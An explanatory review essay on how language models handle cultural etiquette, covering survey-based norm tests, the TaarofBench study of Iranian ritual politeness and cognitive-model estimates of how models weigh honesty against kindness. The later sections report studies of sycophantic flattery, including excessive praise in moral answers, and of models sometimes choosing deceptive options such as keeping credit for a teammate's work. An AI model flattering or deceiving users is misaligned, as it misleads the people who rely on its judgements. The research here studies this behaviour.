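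The models did worst in Africa, where the correlation between their estimates and the ratings within a society averaged 0.76 to 0.79, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 in the West and Latin America. Across all societies, errors fell as economic and social development rose. Most of this trend disappeared when Eriksson and colleagues allowed for how unusual each society's norms are and how widely its ratings vary from one scenario to another, so it isn't clear evidence of Western bias. All four models exaggerated the contrast between good and bad behaviour by a third or more. This adds most to the errors in societies whose people draw the contrast less sharply, which tend to be less developed.

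The models showed a clearer Western tilt when the prompt named no society. In three models, the resulting estimates were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. They weren't especially close to Americans' survey answers, though.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation between predicted and real patterns across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more explicitly about differences in what counts as vulgar. For example, travel guides may well warn couples not to kiss in public, but few describe how attitudes to reading a newspaper at the dinner table differ between neighbouring countries.

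This bears on the worry because rules about kissing in public depend on attitudes just as much as rules about newspapers do, and the models represent differences in the kissing rules quite well. They seem to lack text about the newspaper rules. A system could still violate a local custom because it has no information about it, just as it might not know the local bus timetable.

The models also had difficulty estimating changes over time. Eriksson and colleagues had them estimate ratings for 2003 and the present, then compared the estimated changes with those between two real surveys. Guessing that everything had become more acceptable would have been right 56 percent of the time. Gemini was right 65 percent of the time, and the other three models between 46 and 52 percent.

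### Whether the average is the right answer

Both survey studies count the average opinion as correct, but an average can hide disagreement. If four people rate a scenario 5, 5, 5 and 5, everyone finds it tolerable. If they rate it 9, 8, 3 and 0, the average is still 5, but one of them is appalled. Anyone trying not to offend needs to tell these cases apart, and a model could predict every average perfectly without being able to do so.

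Such splits are common in the American data, though people nearly all agree on some scenarios. The margins of error imply that the standard deviation of ratings ranges from well under one point to more than three, depending on the scenario. The highest possible value is 4.5, when half the people choose 0 and half choose 9.

Older tests often assumed that people within a culture share the same norms. Kamruzzaman and colleagues write that "a norm is universal within its cultural context", which can't be right if the context is a whole country. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, criticise benchmarks that treat people's views of everyday matters as uniform. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found that people's judgements vary within a culture and don't fit one fixed national label.

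Some of the disagreement is between groups that each have settled conventions. One congregation may sing and shout while another sits in silence, so the average for singing in church fits neither. Averages for single behaviours also leave out the order in which people do things. In Iran, the ritual courtesy of taarof can require a guest to refuse an offer before accepting it.

Still, knowing the average is useful. A receptionist who knows nothing about the next guest can hardly do better than treat him as most people would like, and much of ordinary politeness consists of doing this. Someone who predicts these averages better than nearly all Americans therefore knows something about American manners. But a competent receptionist also adjusts when the guest turns out to be unusually formal, and the surveys can't test for this because their scenarios leave out who is present. "Argue at a party,"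 for example, could mean contradicting an old friend or the host's elderly father.

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, argue that social intelligence also includes anticipating who will enforce a norm and how. Even if a long phone call has the same appropriateness rating on a bus and in a theatre, the caller may get a glare on the bus but have to leave the theatre.

A fairer test of etiquette would have models predict the whole spread of ratings, including how it differs between churchgoers and others or between older and younger people. It would also give human participants the same task.

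## Taarof: ritual politeness in Iran

*Taarof* is a system of ritual politeness in Iran in which what people say often differs from what they mean. For example, a taxi driver who wants his fare may say at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." An Iranian passenger would insist on paying, but a foreign visitor might thank him and get out. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a test of taarof for language models. In English, the models tested behaved much like the foreign visitor.

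### What the driver means

The driver's words don't show that he wants the money. He shows respect by treating the passenger as a guest, and the passenger returns it by refusing to take advantage of him. Both save face, and the driver gets paid. Insisting on paying is also fairly safe if the offer is sincere, because the driver can repeat it. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes the usual pattern with food, in which a guest refuses twice and accepts the third offer, the "real" one.

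A reply can be right at one stage of a taarof exchange and wrong at the next. In one TaarofBench scenario, a guest who is full has already declined chocolate a couple of times. The host says, "I won't take no for an answer." The guest should then accept a piece out of respect, even without meaning to eat it. A non-Iranian who played the guest answered, "Excuse me? I said no!"

Rank matters too. An employee whose boss offers him coffee should decline at first, but a chief executive whose employee has brought a traditional tea to a meeting should accept it, because declining could seem disrespectful. A chief executive should at first decline a glass of water from a board member, and a student should taste the cake that a cooking instructor is unsure about. The right response seems to depend more on what a refusal would mean than on whether the offer comes from a superior or a subordinate. Refusing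 the coffee or the water spares someone a little trouble, whereas refusing the tea or the cake rejects something a person has already made an effort over. Rank more clearly affects who gets the better chair and who gives an opinion first when a family plans a holiday.

### How TaarofBench works

Sadr and colleagues encode each scenario as six pieces of information:

$$I = \{E, R_u, R_m, C, U, A_{exp}\}$$

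In the taxi scenario, the environment $E$ is the car, the user's role $R_u$ is the driver, the model's role $R_m$ is the passenger, and the context $C$ is the end of the ride. $U$ is what the driver says, and $A_{exp}$ is the expected behaviour, which is to insist on paying. The model gets everything except $A_{exp}$ and writes the passenger's next line. The prompt includes the Iranian setting but no reference to taarof or politeness, so the test measures whether a model follows the custom without being told to. The test covers only role-play, however, and a model that plays a passenger well may still be tactless with its users.

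The researchers collected 30 kinds of taarof from 15 academic and cultural sources. They wrote scenarios by hand and had GPT-4 make two variations of each, for 450 in total. About 70 percent call for taarof. In the rest it would be out of place, as with the employee's tea. Five native speakers reviewed the set, but it still contains some odd scenes, such as a professor in Iran who invites his students to a Thanksgiving dinner. Each original also shares a rule with its two variations, so the set is less varied than 450 separately written scenarios would be.

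GPT-4 also marked the replies. It checked each reply against the expected behaviour and answered yes or no, so marking required applying a stated rule but no knowledge of Persian manners. It agreed with human markers on 94 percent of a sample of 50 replies. Because the sample is small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 84 and 98 percent, which is accurate enough to support the large differences that follow but not small ones.

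### Models and people

The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. For comparison, 33 people each answered 30 of the scenarios. A third were native Persian speakers, a third were not Iranian, and a third were heritage speakers, who typically learn a language from family in a country where most people speak another.

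| | Taarof called for (% correct) | Directness called for (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models, in English | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models' scores resemble those of the non-Iranians in both columns. A model with no knowledge of taarof that answered every offer with friendly thanks would probably produce a similar pattern, since thanks are correct whenever the situation calls for directness. The models did best with gifts and worst with requests and compliments. They may have done best with gifts because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also include an initial refusal.

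The human scores are imprecise because each group had only eleven people, who answered only a sample of what the models answered. But a gap of 40 points between native speakers and the best model is unlikely to be due to chance. Native speakers scored 81.8 percent, departing from the answer key almost one time in five, so some of the rules that the researchers took from books may be stricter than everyday practice.

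### The same scenes in Persian

When Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios that call for taarof into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent, higher than the heritage speakers' score. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points and Claude 25.2, while Llama 3 gained 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. Translation adds no information about Iran, so the larger models must already have had a good deal of information about taarof that they didn't use in English.

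Naming the country affected scores much less than writing the prompts in Persian. When the researchers deleted "in Iran" from the English prompts, the three larger models scored about the same as before, while Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna 4.5. Persian prompts probably help because a model continuing a conversation in Persian draws on the Persian conversations in its training text, where people refuse tea or insist on paying a driver more often than they do in English text.

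*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) suggests that models do badly on TaarofBench because they were trained mostly on other languages, whose speakers expect different behaviour. That may well explain how the models behave in English, but their training data must have included taarof.

There are two reasons for caution. A model that simply declined more often in Persian would also do better on these scenarios, even if it couldn't tell when declining was right. The English prompt also told the model to reply in English, so it may have assumed its character was a foreigner, in which case thanking the driver would be natural.

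Prompt language also affected models' politeness in a study that wasn't testing it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which examined how models handle harmful requests, found that English refusals began with "I cannot do", while Persian refusals often began with an explanation or offered legal alternatives without ever saying no. The researchers think this may reflect norms in the training data, since Persian speakers may find a flat refusal impolite. The study's AI judge missed Persian refusals unless they came at the start of the reply.

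More recent models show a similar gap between what they can do and what they do by default. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek et al., 2026), native Arabic speakers rated models' answers to 1,623 requests for advice and opinions from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 and GPT-5 3.55. With one added sentence telling them to answer from Arabic cultural norms, Gemini reached 4.57 and GPT-5 4.15, according to a scoring model trained on the human ratings. Asking in English instead of Arabic lowered the scores of five of the six models. A higher score isn't always an improvement, because most of the requests concern religion, gender, vice and politics, where people may reasonably not want a model to adopt the majority's view.

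Translating the questions helped much less in Eriksson and colleagues' survey test, perhaps because Persian conversations contain taarof itself but not survey averages.

Training on more Persian text doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with this extra training, scored slightly below Llama 3 in English. Sakhaeirad and colleagues compared the later Llama 3.1 with its Persian version, Dorna2, on 81 Persian customs, mostly superstitions and ceremonies but also taarof. For each custom, people follow it in one story and break it in another. In one pair of stories, an elderly aunt walks into a family gathering, and the younger relatives either stand up or greet her warmly from their seats. Llama 3.1 accepted 63 percent of the correct behaviour and rejected 73 percent of the violations. Dorna2 accepted 91 percent of the correct behaviour but rejected only 30 percent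 of the violations.

The average of the two figures fell only from 68 percent to about 61, so Dorna2 was mostly just more likely to say yes. Sakhaeirad and colleagues interpret the results as a collapse in reasoning, but they also suggest that Persian texts mention traditions mainly with approval, which would explain the additional yes answers.

### Polite words and the wrong move

Llama 3's replies seldom sounded rude, even when they failed to meet the Persian norm. Sadr and colleagues ran the replies through Polite Guard, an Intel program that sorts text into four politeness classes. The program rated 84.5 percent of them "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7 percent met the Persian norm. At least two in five replies were therefore polite by the program's standard but failed to follow the custom.

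For example, a co-worker offers to share his lunch, and the model answers, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." A fellow student praises the model's handwriting, and it thanks him and adds that it has been practising. At a picnic, a friend asks whether the model likes her sandwich, and it says the sandwich is a bit too plain. These replies are full of thanks and appreciation, and the one about the sandwich even acknowledges the friend's effort.

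Polite Guard classifies wording, whereas taarof mostly governs whether the speaker accepts or declines, asks or holds back. In Brown and Levinson's terms, "I'd love to try some" is good positive politeness, because it shows that the speaker likes what was offered. But taarof requires the speaker to show reluctance to impose, and accepting doesn't do that, however politely it is worded. A tester who measures politeness by thanks, hedges and apologies will miss this mistake.

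Models may fail some taarof scenarios even though they know the custom. Taarof can require a hungry guest to say that he isn't hungry, and some of the non-Iranian participants avoided the reply taarof calls for because it would have felt rude or insincere to them. Training models to be honest might have a similar effect, but TaarofBench can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the custom from one that knows it but answers frankly.

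### Declining for the wrong reason

The researchers also wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the gender of a character. All the models followed taarof more often when the user was a woman. The difference was clearest for GPT-4o (43.6 percent with women and 30.9 with men) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (46.4 and 32.7). This could reflect real behaviour, since earlier research suggests that Iranians may use more taarof with women.

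The reasons the models gave suggest that they sometimes relied on gender stereotypes rather than an understanding of taarof. When a female co-worker offered GPT-4o some of her lunch, it declined on the ground that sharing food was not appropriate, "especially given our genders". Taarof requires a refusal, but this one would probably embarrass her far more than a plain yes. In another scenario, GPT-4o insisted on paying for dinner because the man customarily does, although it had not been told that its character was a man. Non-Iranian participants reasoned similarly, and one wrote that "as a gentleman" he would not let a woman pay for him.

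Taarof applies equally to men and women in these scenarios, so some of the models' correct answers came from chivalry and matched the custom by coincidence. Their scores, though already low, may therefore overstate how often they followed taarof.

### Teaching the custom

Adding twelve worked examples to the prompt, one for each topic, raised Llama 3's score on the scenarios that call for taarof from 37.2 to 57.6 percent. Sadr and colleagues infer that the model had some latent knowledge of taarof. But the examples are weaker evidence for this than the Persian prompts, because the examples show the model what to do.

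They then trained Llama 3 on 532 labelled replies and tested it on 105 scenarios kept out of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good replies, brought its score to 59.0 percent. Direct preference optimization, which trains it to favour a good reply over a bad one to the same scene, brought the score to 79.5 percent, close to the native speakers' 81.8. The score also rose from 63.0 to 70.4 percent in scenarios where directness is right, which suggests that the model had not simply learned to refuse everything, although the gain is only two scenarios.

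The results don't show that the trained model has a native speaker's command of taarof. GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and marked the test, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-4 accepts. The test also used new scenes with the same kinds of taarof as the training. In one scene counted as a success, a friend at a cinema offers to pay for the popcorn, and the model insists on paying because "you're a guest in our home", which is an appropriate formula for a host at home but doesn't fit a cinema.

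The scenarios also end after one reply, so a model that would decline the tea every time it was offered would still pass, even though refusing every offer would offend the host in practice.

### Newer models and other customs

All five models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published TaarofBench results for the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from a test of the opposite skill, noticing hostility in polite words. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese drama set at the imperial court. In one scene a consort tells a pregnant rival, "Sister Fucha is truly blessed, with child in just a handful of days." Everyone knows the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the consort is hinting that the child isn't his.

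GPT-6 Astra correctly judged whether a line was sincerely polite, mockingly polite or openly rude 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.2 percent for GPT-4o. It did less well at describing how each listener would react, earning 58.4 percent of the available marks. The answer key rests on one commentator's reading of the series. Still, the improvement over GPT-4o is large, so current models would probably also do better than 42 percent with the taxi driver. It is less certain that they would do so in English without a hint, because the questions in Kang and colleagues' test are directly about the polite words, unlike those in TaarofBench.

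Tests of other customs are appearing, though most are small. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a Japanese task in which the model must complete a refusal. Some of the wrong options are direct refusals that are grammatical but socially inappropriate. *Nunchi-Bench* (2025) covers Korean superstitions. In its "trap" questions, a user who doesn't know Korean culture asks for advice about a plan that would violate a superstition. Each question has two versions, one that says the user's friends or relatives are Korean and one that leaves out their background. A similar pair of questions about taarof would have a traveller ask the model, in English, whether to accept a driver's offer of a free ride.

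## Honesty against kindness: measuring the weight a model gives each

A guest who observes taarof may have to say he isn't hungry when he is. People elsewhere also trade honesty against feelings, for example when a friend asks how her cake tastes and it deserves one star out of five. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used questions like this in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* to estimate how much weight language models put on giving information and how much on sparing feelings. Their estimates rest on a mathematical account of polite speech that Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) developed in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* to explain what people say.

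Murthy and colleagues tested models in situations where giving information conflicts with sparing feelings, and compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. The reasoning models put relatively more weight on information. This is weak evidence that training for correct results lowers the weight on feelings, because they compared each reasoning model with a different model, and the estimated weight on feelings fell clearly in only one of three model families.

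### The cake and the eight remarks

In Yoon's experiment, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems, how it was. Participants learned Ann's real opinion, rated from zero to three hearts, and her goal, which was to give accurate feedback, make Bob feel good, or both. They then chose what she would say from eight remarks, each saying that the poem was or wasn't terrible, bad, good or amazing. The 202 participants, all in the United States, each answered for every combination of rating and goal.

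A negated remark such as "It wasn't amazing" is true of almost any poem, so it gives Bob less information than "it was terrible", but it also hurts less.

Murthy and colleagues gave language models the same kinds of scenarios, about things such as cakes, poems and presentations. They changed the scale to one to five stars, which is common in the online reviews that models are trained on. They also worded the question in three ways, asking what a character would say, what "you" would say, or what "I", the user, should say. The models could answer only by giving the letter of one of the listed remarks.

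A speaker who says "not amazing" might care a little about the listener's feelings, or might mainly want to look considerate, so counting the remarks doesn't directly measure the weight given to honesty or kindness. The mathematical account, called the politeness model below, is meant to separate these possibilities.

### Weighing truth against feelings

The politeness model belongs to the *Rational Speech Act* framework, in which speakers choose their words by working out what a listener will infer from them. It starts with a *literal listener*, $L_0$, who takes every remark at face value:

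$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](s)\,P(s)$$

$u$ is the remark and $s$ is the number of stars the cake deserves. $[\![u]\!](s)$ is the probability that the remark is literally true of a cake with that rating, and $P(s)$ is the probability the listener gave that rating before hearing the remark. $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose everyone would call a one-star cake terrible, a quarter of people would call a two-star cake terrible, and nobody would say it of a better one. If a literal listener considers all ratings equally likely before she hears "terrible", she then gives one star a probability of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and two stars a probability of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. She therefore expects a rating of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

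The *first speaker*, $S_1$, wants this listener to learn the truth and to feel good. The speaker scores each remark as follows:

$$U_{S_1}(u; s, \phi) = \phi \,\ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + (1-\phi)\,\mathbb{E}_{L_0}[V \mid u]$$

The first term measures information. It is zero if the listener is certain of the true rating and falls as she thinks that rating less likely. The second term measures feelings. $V$ is the value the listener places on a rating, which the politeness model sets equal to the number of stars, and $\mathbb{E}_{L_0}[V \mid u]$ is the value she expects after hearing the remark. The *mixture* $\phi$ runs from 0, where only feelings count, to 1, where only information counts.

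The speaker doesn't always choose the remark with the best score:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s, \phi) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, U_{S_1}(u; s, \phi)\big)$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how reliably the speaker picks the better remark. At $\alpha = 0$ the choice is random, and at very high values the speaker always picks the best remark.

The table shows the calculation for three of the remarks about the one-star cake, using natural logarithms and $\alpha = 1$. The probabilities and expected ratings are invented.

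| Remark | Chance that listener infers one star | Rating she expects | Score at φ = 0.9 | Score at φ = 0.5 | Score at φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.08 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| "not amazing" | 0.25 | 2.5 | −1.00 | 0.56 | 1.33 |
| "good" | 0.01 | 4.08 | −3.74 | −0.26 | 1.47 |

For instance, "not amazing" at $\phi = 0.5$ scores $0.5 \times \ln 0.25 + 0.5 \times 2.5 = -0.69 + 1.25 = 0.56$. With these numbers, the speaker prefers "terrible" when $\phi$ is above about 0.53, "not amazing" when it is between about 0.33 and 0.53, and "good" when it is below about 0.33.

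At $\phi = 0.5$, "terrible" and "not amazing" score almost the same. A speaker with $\alpha = 1$ who could choose only "terrible", "not amazing" or "good" would say them 39, 42 and 19 percent of the time, respectively. With $\alpha = 5$, the figures would be 41, 58 and 1 percent. Murthy and colleagues' estimates of $\alpha$ for language models averaged between 3.5 and 6.2, depending on the model family, so the models' choices seem to depend on the scores.

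### Wanting to look honest or kind

Most listeners don't take "your cake was good" at face value. They wonder whether the speaker is just being nice. The politeness model therefore adds a *pragmatic listener*, $L_1$, who knows that speakers weigh truth against feelings and infers both the rating and the mixture from the remark:

$$P_{L_1}(s, \phi \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s, \phi)\,P(s)\,P(\phi)$$

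$P(\phi)$ is how likely she thought each mixture beforehand. The *second speaker*, $S_2$, foresees these inferences and cares about three things:

$$U_{\text{total}} = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P_{L_1}(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, \mathbb{E}_{L_1}[V \mid u] + \omega_{\text{pre}} \ln P_{L_1}(\phi \mid u)$$

The weight $\omega_{\text{inf}}$ applies to the goal of informing the listener, $\omega_{\text{soc}}$ to making her feel good, and $\omega_{\text{pre}}$ to giving a certain impression of oneself. The three weights add up to 1. The second speaker chooses among the remarks by the same rule as the first, with $U_{\text{total}}$ as the score.

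The symbol $\phi$ now stands for the mixture that the second speaker wants the listener to *attribute* to her. The weight she actually puts on the listener's feelings is $\omega_{\text{soc}}$. These can differ, since someone could care a great deal about seeming kind and very little about whether her friend is happy.

The three remarks show why self-presentation favours vagueness. For simplicity, suppose the friend already knows that the cake deserves one star and thinks the speaker's mixture is equally likely to be 0.9, 0.5 or 0.3. If she hears "terrible", she gives 0.9 a probability of 54 percent. If she hears "good", she gives 0.3 a probability of about two-thirds. A speaker who wants to look balanced does best with "not amazing", which raises the probability of 0.5 to 39 percent, compared with 30 percent after either of the other remarks.

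Yoon and colleagues reached this version in stages. *Talking with tact* balanced kindness against information, and *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing* extended the account to remarks with negation. The 2020 study added self-presentation as a way out for speakers who can't be both fully honest and fully kind. Oddly, this addition also implies that someone who wants to *look* informative should speak more negatively than someone who simply wants to inform.

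### The weights people showed

Yoon and colleagues then worked backwards from participants' choices to the weights that best explained them.

| Goal given to people | Information ($\omega_{\text{inf}}$) | Feelings ($\omega_{\text{soc}}$) | Self-presentation ($\omega_{\text{pre}}$) | Projected mixture ($\phi$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
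| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

People who wanted to be both honest and kind tended to describe very bad poems with remarks such as "it wasn't terrible". This is strictly false if the poem deserves zero hearts, but it is vague enough to let the poet suspect the truth. Only the version of the politeness model with all three weights reproduced this preference.

The table also shows that $\phi$ is almost the same when people try to be kind (0.37) as when they try to be both kind and informative (0.36), while their weight on feelings falls from 0.31 to 0.11. A change in $\phi$ is therefore a poor guide to a change in how much somebody cares about the listener's feelings. This matters because the clearest difference between language models was in $\phi$.

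### What reasoning models chose

Murthy and colleagues fitted the same weights to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including ordinary models and reasoning models set to low or medium effort. When the researchers gave the models no goal, $\phi$, which runs from 0 to 1, was higher in the reasoning models than in the ordinary ones, by 0.228 at low effort and 0.211 at medium effort. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference between low and medium effort was not. The reasoning models' choices therefore look like those of a speaker who wants to seem frank.

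The second speaker's own weights gave a less uniform picture:

| Family | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change in weight on information | Change in weight on feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Higher (p = 0.005) | Lower (p = 0.001) |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-4o | o4-mini | Higher (p = 0.007) | Not significant (p = 0.06) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not significant (p = 0.43) | Not significant (p = 0.20) |

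The comparisons for Anthropic and OpenAI use low effort as the baseline. These tests seem to rest on very few numbers, probably one for each of the three wordings on either side, so OpenAI's 0.06 does not prove that nothing changed. But a claim that reasoning models generally give less weight to feelings would need more than one clear case in three.

*Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025), a plain-language account, describes the finding as reasoning models favouring information over kindness by default. The paper's later abstract says only that a small reasoning budget amplifies models' behavioural profiles, which fits the table better.

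### Whether training for correct results is the cause

Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than reasoning, and o4-mini differs from ChatGPT-4o in size as well. Any change in the pretraining text, the preference data or the developer's idea of a good assistant could have shifted the weight a model gives to honesty or kindness. Murthy and colleagues cite OpenAI's own account of sycophancy in GPT-4o, so ChatGPT-4o may have been an unusually flattering baseline. A better comparison was easily available for Anthropic, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with its reasoning switched on or off. One passage of the paper lists 3.7 for both conditions, but the list of model versions and the reported results show that the model without reasoning was 3.5.

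The worry is about training reasoning models on correct results, but deliberating before answering might have its own effect. Even a comparison within one model would leave open whether the training or the deliberation was responsible for any difference.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave open models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, your manager praises you for an analysis that a teammate produced, and telling the truth will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models had to either choose at once or first deliberate for up to 64 sentences. They leaned towards the honest option about 80 percent of the time when they chose at once, and deliberating made them more honest. The main experiments used models not specifically trained to write out reasoning, so deliberation can push a model towards honesty without any extra training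 on correct results.

The models' reasoning doesn't seem to be what made them honest. Another model read the deliberations with the decision cut off and tried to predict it. It was right about 97 percent of the time when the decision was honest, but only about 53 percent when it was deceptive, which is no better than guessing. Rewording a dilemma also reversed deceptive choices much more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers are less stable, so almost any disturbance, including long deliberation, tends to move the model back to honesty. Perhaps the same thing happens with the cake, and a reasoning model drifts from "good" to "not amazing" without reconsidering the friend's feelings. But honesty in these dilemmas mostly costs money, and giving a teammate the credit is hardly unkind, so the result doesn't show that deliberation lowers the weight a model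 gives to feelings.

Other evidence is mixed. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) had earlier fitted a related cognitive model to language models. They studied conflicts such as whether to round the time for someone who wants a quick answer. Asking models to reason step by step pushed them towards helpfulness and away from honesty. Being helpful isn't the same as being kind, but both can conflict with the literal truth. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) fits the worry better. It found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperates less than GPT-4o in economic games, though this too is a comparison between two different models. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent link between how long models that handle both images and text reasoned and how often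 they gave in to a user's pressure.

The direct test would be to reward one model only for correct answers in mathematics and ask it the cake question at regular intervals during training. If the weight it gave to feelings fell steadily, that would be good evidence for the worry. Murthy and colleagues followed models through training, but they used preference data.

### What preference training changed

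The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on each of two preference datasets using each of two training methods, which gave eight combinations. UltraFeedback rewards truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements from Anthropic, puts more emphasis on harmlessness.

Training on UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information, and training on HH-RLHF led to a higher weight on feelings. The largest shifts came within the first quarter of training. But whichever data the models were trained on, Qwen kept a higher weight on information and a lower weight on self-presentation than Llama. The starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data.

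Like the emotion vectors that survived Claude's post-training, this counts against the premise that a system learns only what serves its latest reward. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found something similar in reward models, which score answers during preference training. Their biases depended on which pretrained model they were built on, even when the researchers controlled for the amount and source of preference data.

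Pretraining is less clearly responsible in the cake experiment. Both starting models had already learned to follow instructions, so the lasting difference could come from what their developers did *after* pretraining. The preference training was also short, a single pass through the data. Murthy and colleagues connect Qwen's weight on information with its strength in mathematics, which fits the worry. But one of the two models was bound to be better at mathematics, and there was a fair chance that it would also be the blunter one.

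*RLVER* (2025) trains models by reinforcement learning, using a simulated user's emotion scores as the reward. This reward may teach a model to comfort users even when that means being less truthful. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth also makes models more sycophantic.

### Instructions to be kind or frank

Giving a model a goal moved its weights in the expected direction in all three families. Both $\omega_{\text{inf}}$ and $\phi$ rose when the model was told to give accurate feedback and fell when it was told to make someone feel good. When it was told to do both, the projected mixture became more balanced than by default. The shifts were much larger than in people. Murthy and Qian conclude that models are easily manipulated into dropping some values in favour of others, whereas people keep a balance.

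Part of the gap may come from the wording. Yoon's participants read that Ann wanted to make Bob feel good "but not necessarily give informative feedback". The models received a stronger instruction, that the speaker wanted to make the listener feel good *rather than* give informative feedback, and received it again in their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. People given the stronger instruction twice might also have called the cake amazing, but someone would have to test that.

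The study has no human data to compare with the models' default behaviour, because every human participant had a goal. A reasoning model that answers "terrible" without any instruction may be blunter than most people, but we can't tell from these data.

When the models were told to make someone feel good, their estimated weight on self-presentation rose more than their weight on feelings. Murthy and colleagues regard the combination of low $\phi$, high $\omega_{\text{pre}}$ and low weights on both information and feelings as a signature of sycophancy. This fits a flatterer quite well, since a flatterer wants to *seem* kind without much concern for the other person. But with eight remarks to choose from, a speaker who wants her friend to be happy and one who wants to appear nice will both say "amazing". The estimates may therefore distinguish the two mainly by small differences in how often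 a model picks the less extreme compliments.

This pattern grew stronger when models went from no reasoning to low effort. The reasoning models that seemed franker by default became more flattering than ordinary models when instructed to please. If reasoning made models indifferent to feelings, they should have followed that instruction weakly or not at all. Instead, reasoning seems to help a model carry out its task as it interprets it, and the default interpretation seems to be giving information.

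Less explicit influences can have a similar effect. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude models took notes on a conversation with a user who, for instance, had lost a pet and wanted kindness instead of advice, or was frustrated that lenient feedback had let errors through. When the models later gave feedback on unrelated mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, these notes could make them too flattering or too critical. The weight a model gives to feelings therefore depends partly on its situation, so a single estimate for "Claude" or "Gemini" is rather artificial.

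### What a friend could say instead

Few people whose friend had baked a one-star cake would make any of the eight remarks. They might say that the lemon was a good idea but the middle needed another twenty minutes. That hurts less than "terrible" and tells the friend more, because she can act on it. Much of tact is finding remarks like this, which make the conflict between honesty and kindness less severe, and Yoon's test does not measure that skill.

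Yoon and colleagues acknowledge the limit. Real speakers can choose from a practically unlimited set of remarks, and fitting weights to such a set is technically hard. Murthy and colleagues tried having language models write the alternatives, but smaller models couldn't produce a set that covered the full range from one to five stars, and using the models' probabilities for those remarks caused further problems.

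*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) applies the same politeness model to people and language models, and adds open-ended scenarios to the fixed choices. Haoran Zhao's thesis of the same title reports that models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduce key effects from the earlier research. A model that seems blunt when choosing among eight set remarks may be tactful when it writes its own, or it may be socially sycophantic.

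Researchers have used the method more widely in studies of people. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) adapts it to test whether British and American English speakers differ in how they interpret words or in how much they value being kind. Researchers should ask the same question of language models in different languages.

No one seems to have fitted the weights that the leading language models of 2026 give to honesty and kindness. Newer models still flatter people. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 42 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to moral questions, but in only about 1 percent of its answers on economics.

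### From a fitted weight to a motive

The estimated weights depend on the account of speech used, and a slight change to that account can change them. When Yoon and colleagues left out the term for feelings, the politeness model still explained 96 percent of the variation in people's choices, compared with 97 percent for the full version, but the estimate of $\phi$ for people trying to be kind fell from 0.37 to 0.04. A stricter comparison favoured the full version by a factor of at least 50,000. This is good reason to prefer the full version for people, but there is less reason to prefer it for language models because the account was developed to fit people.

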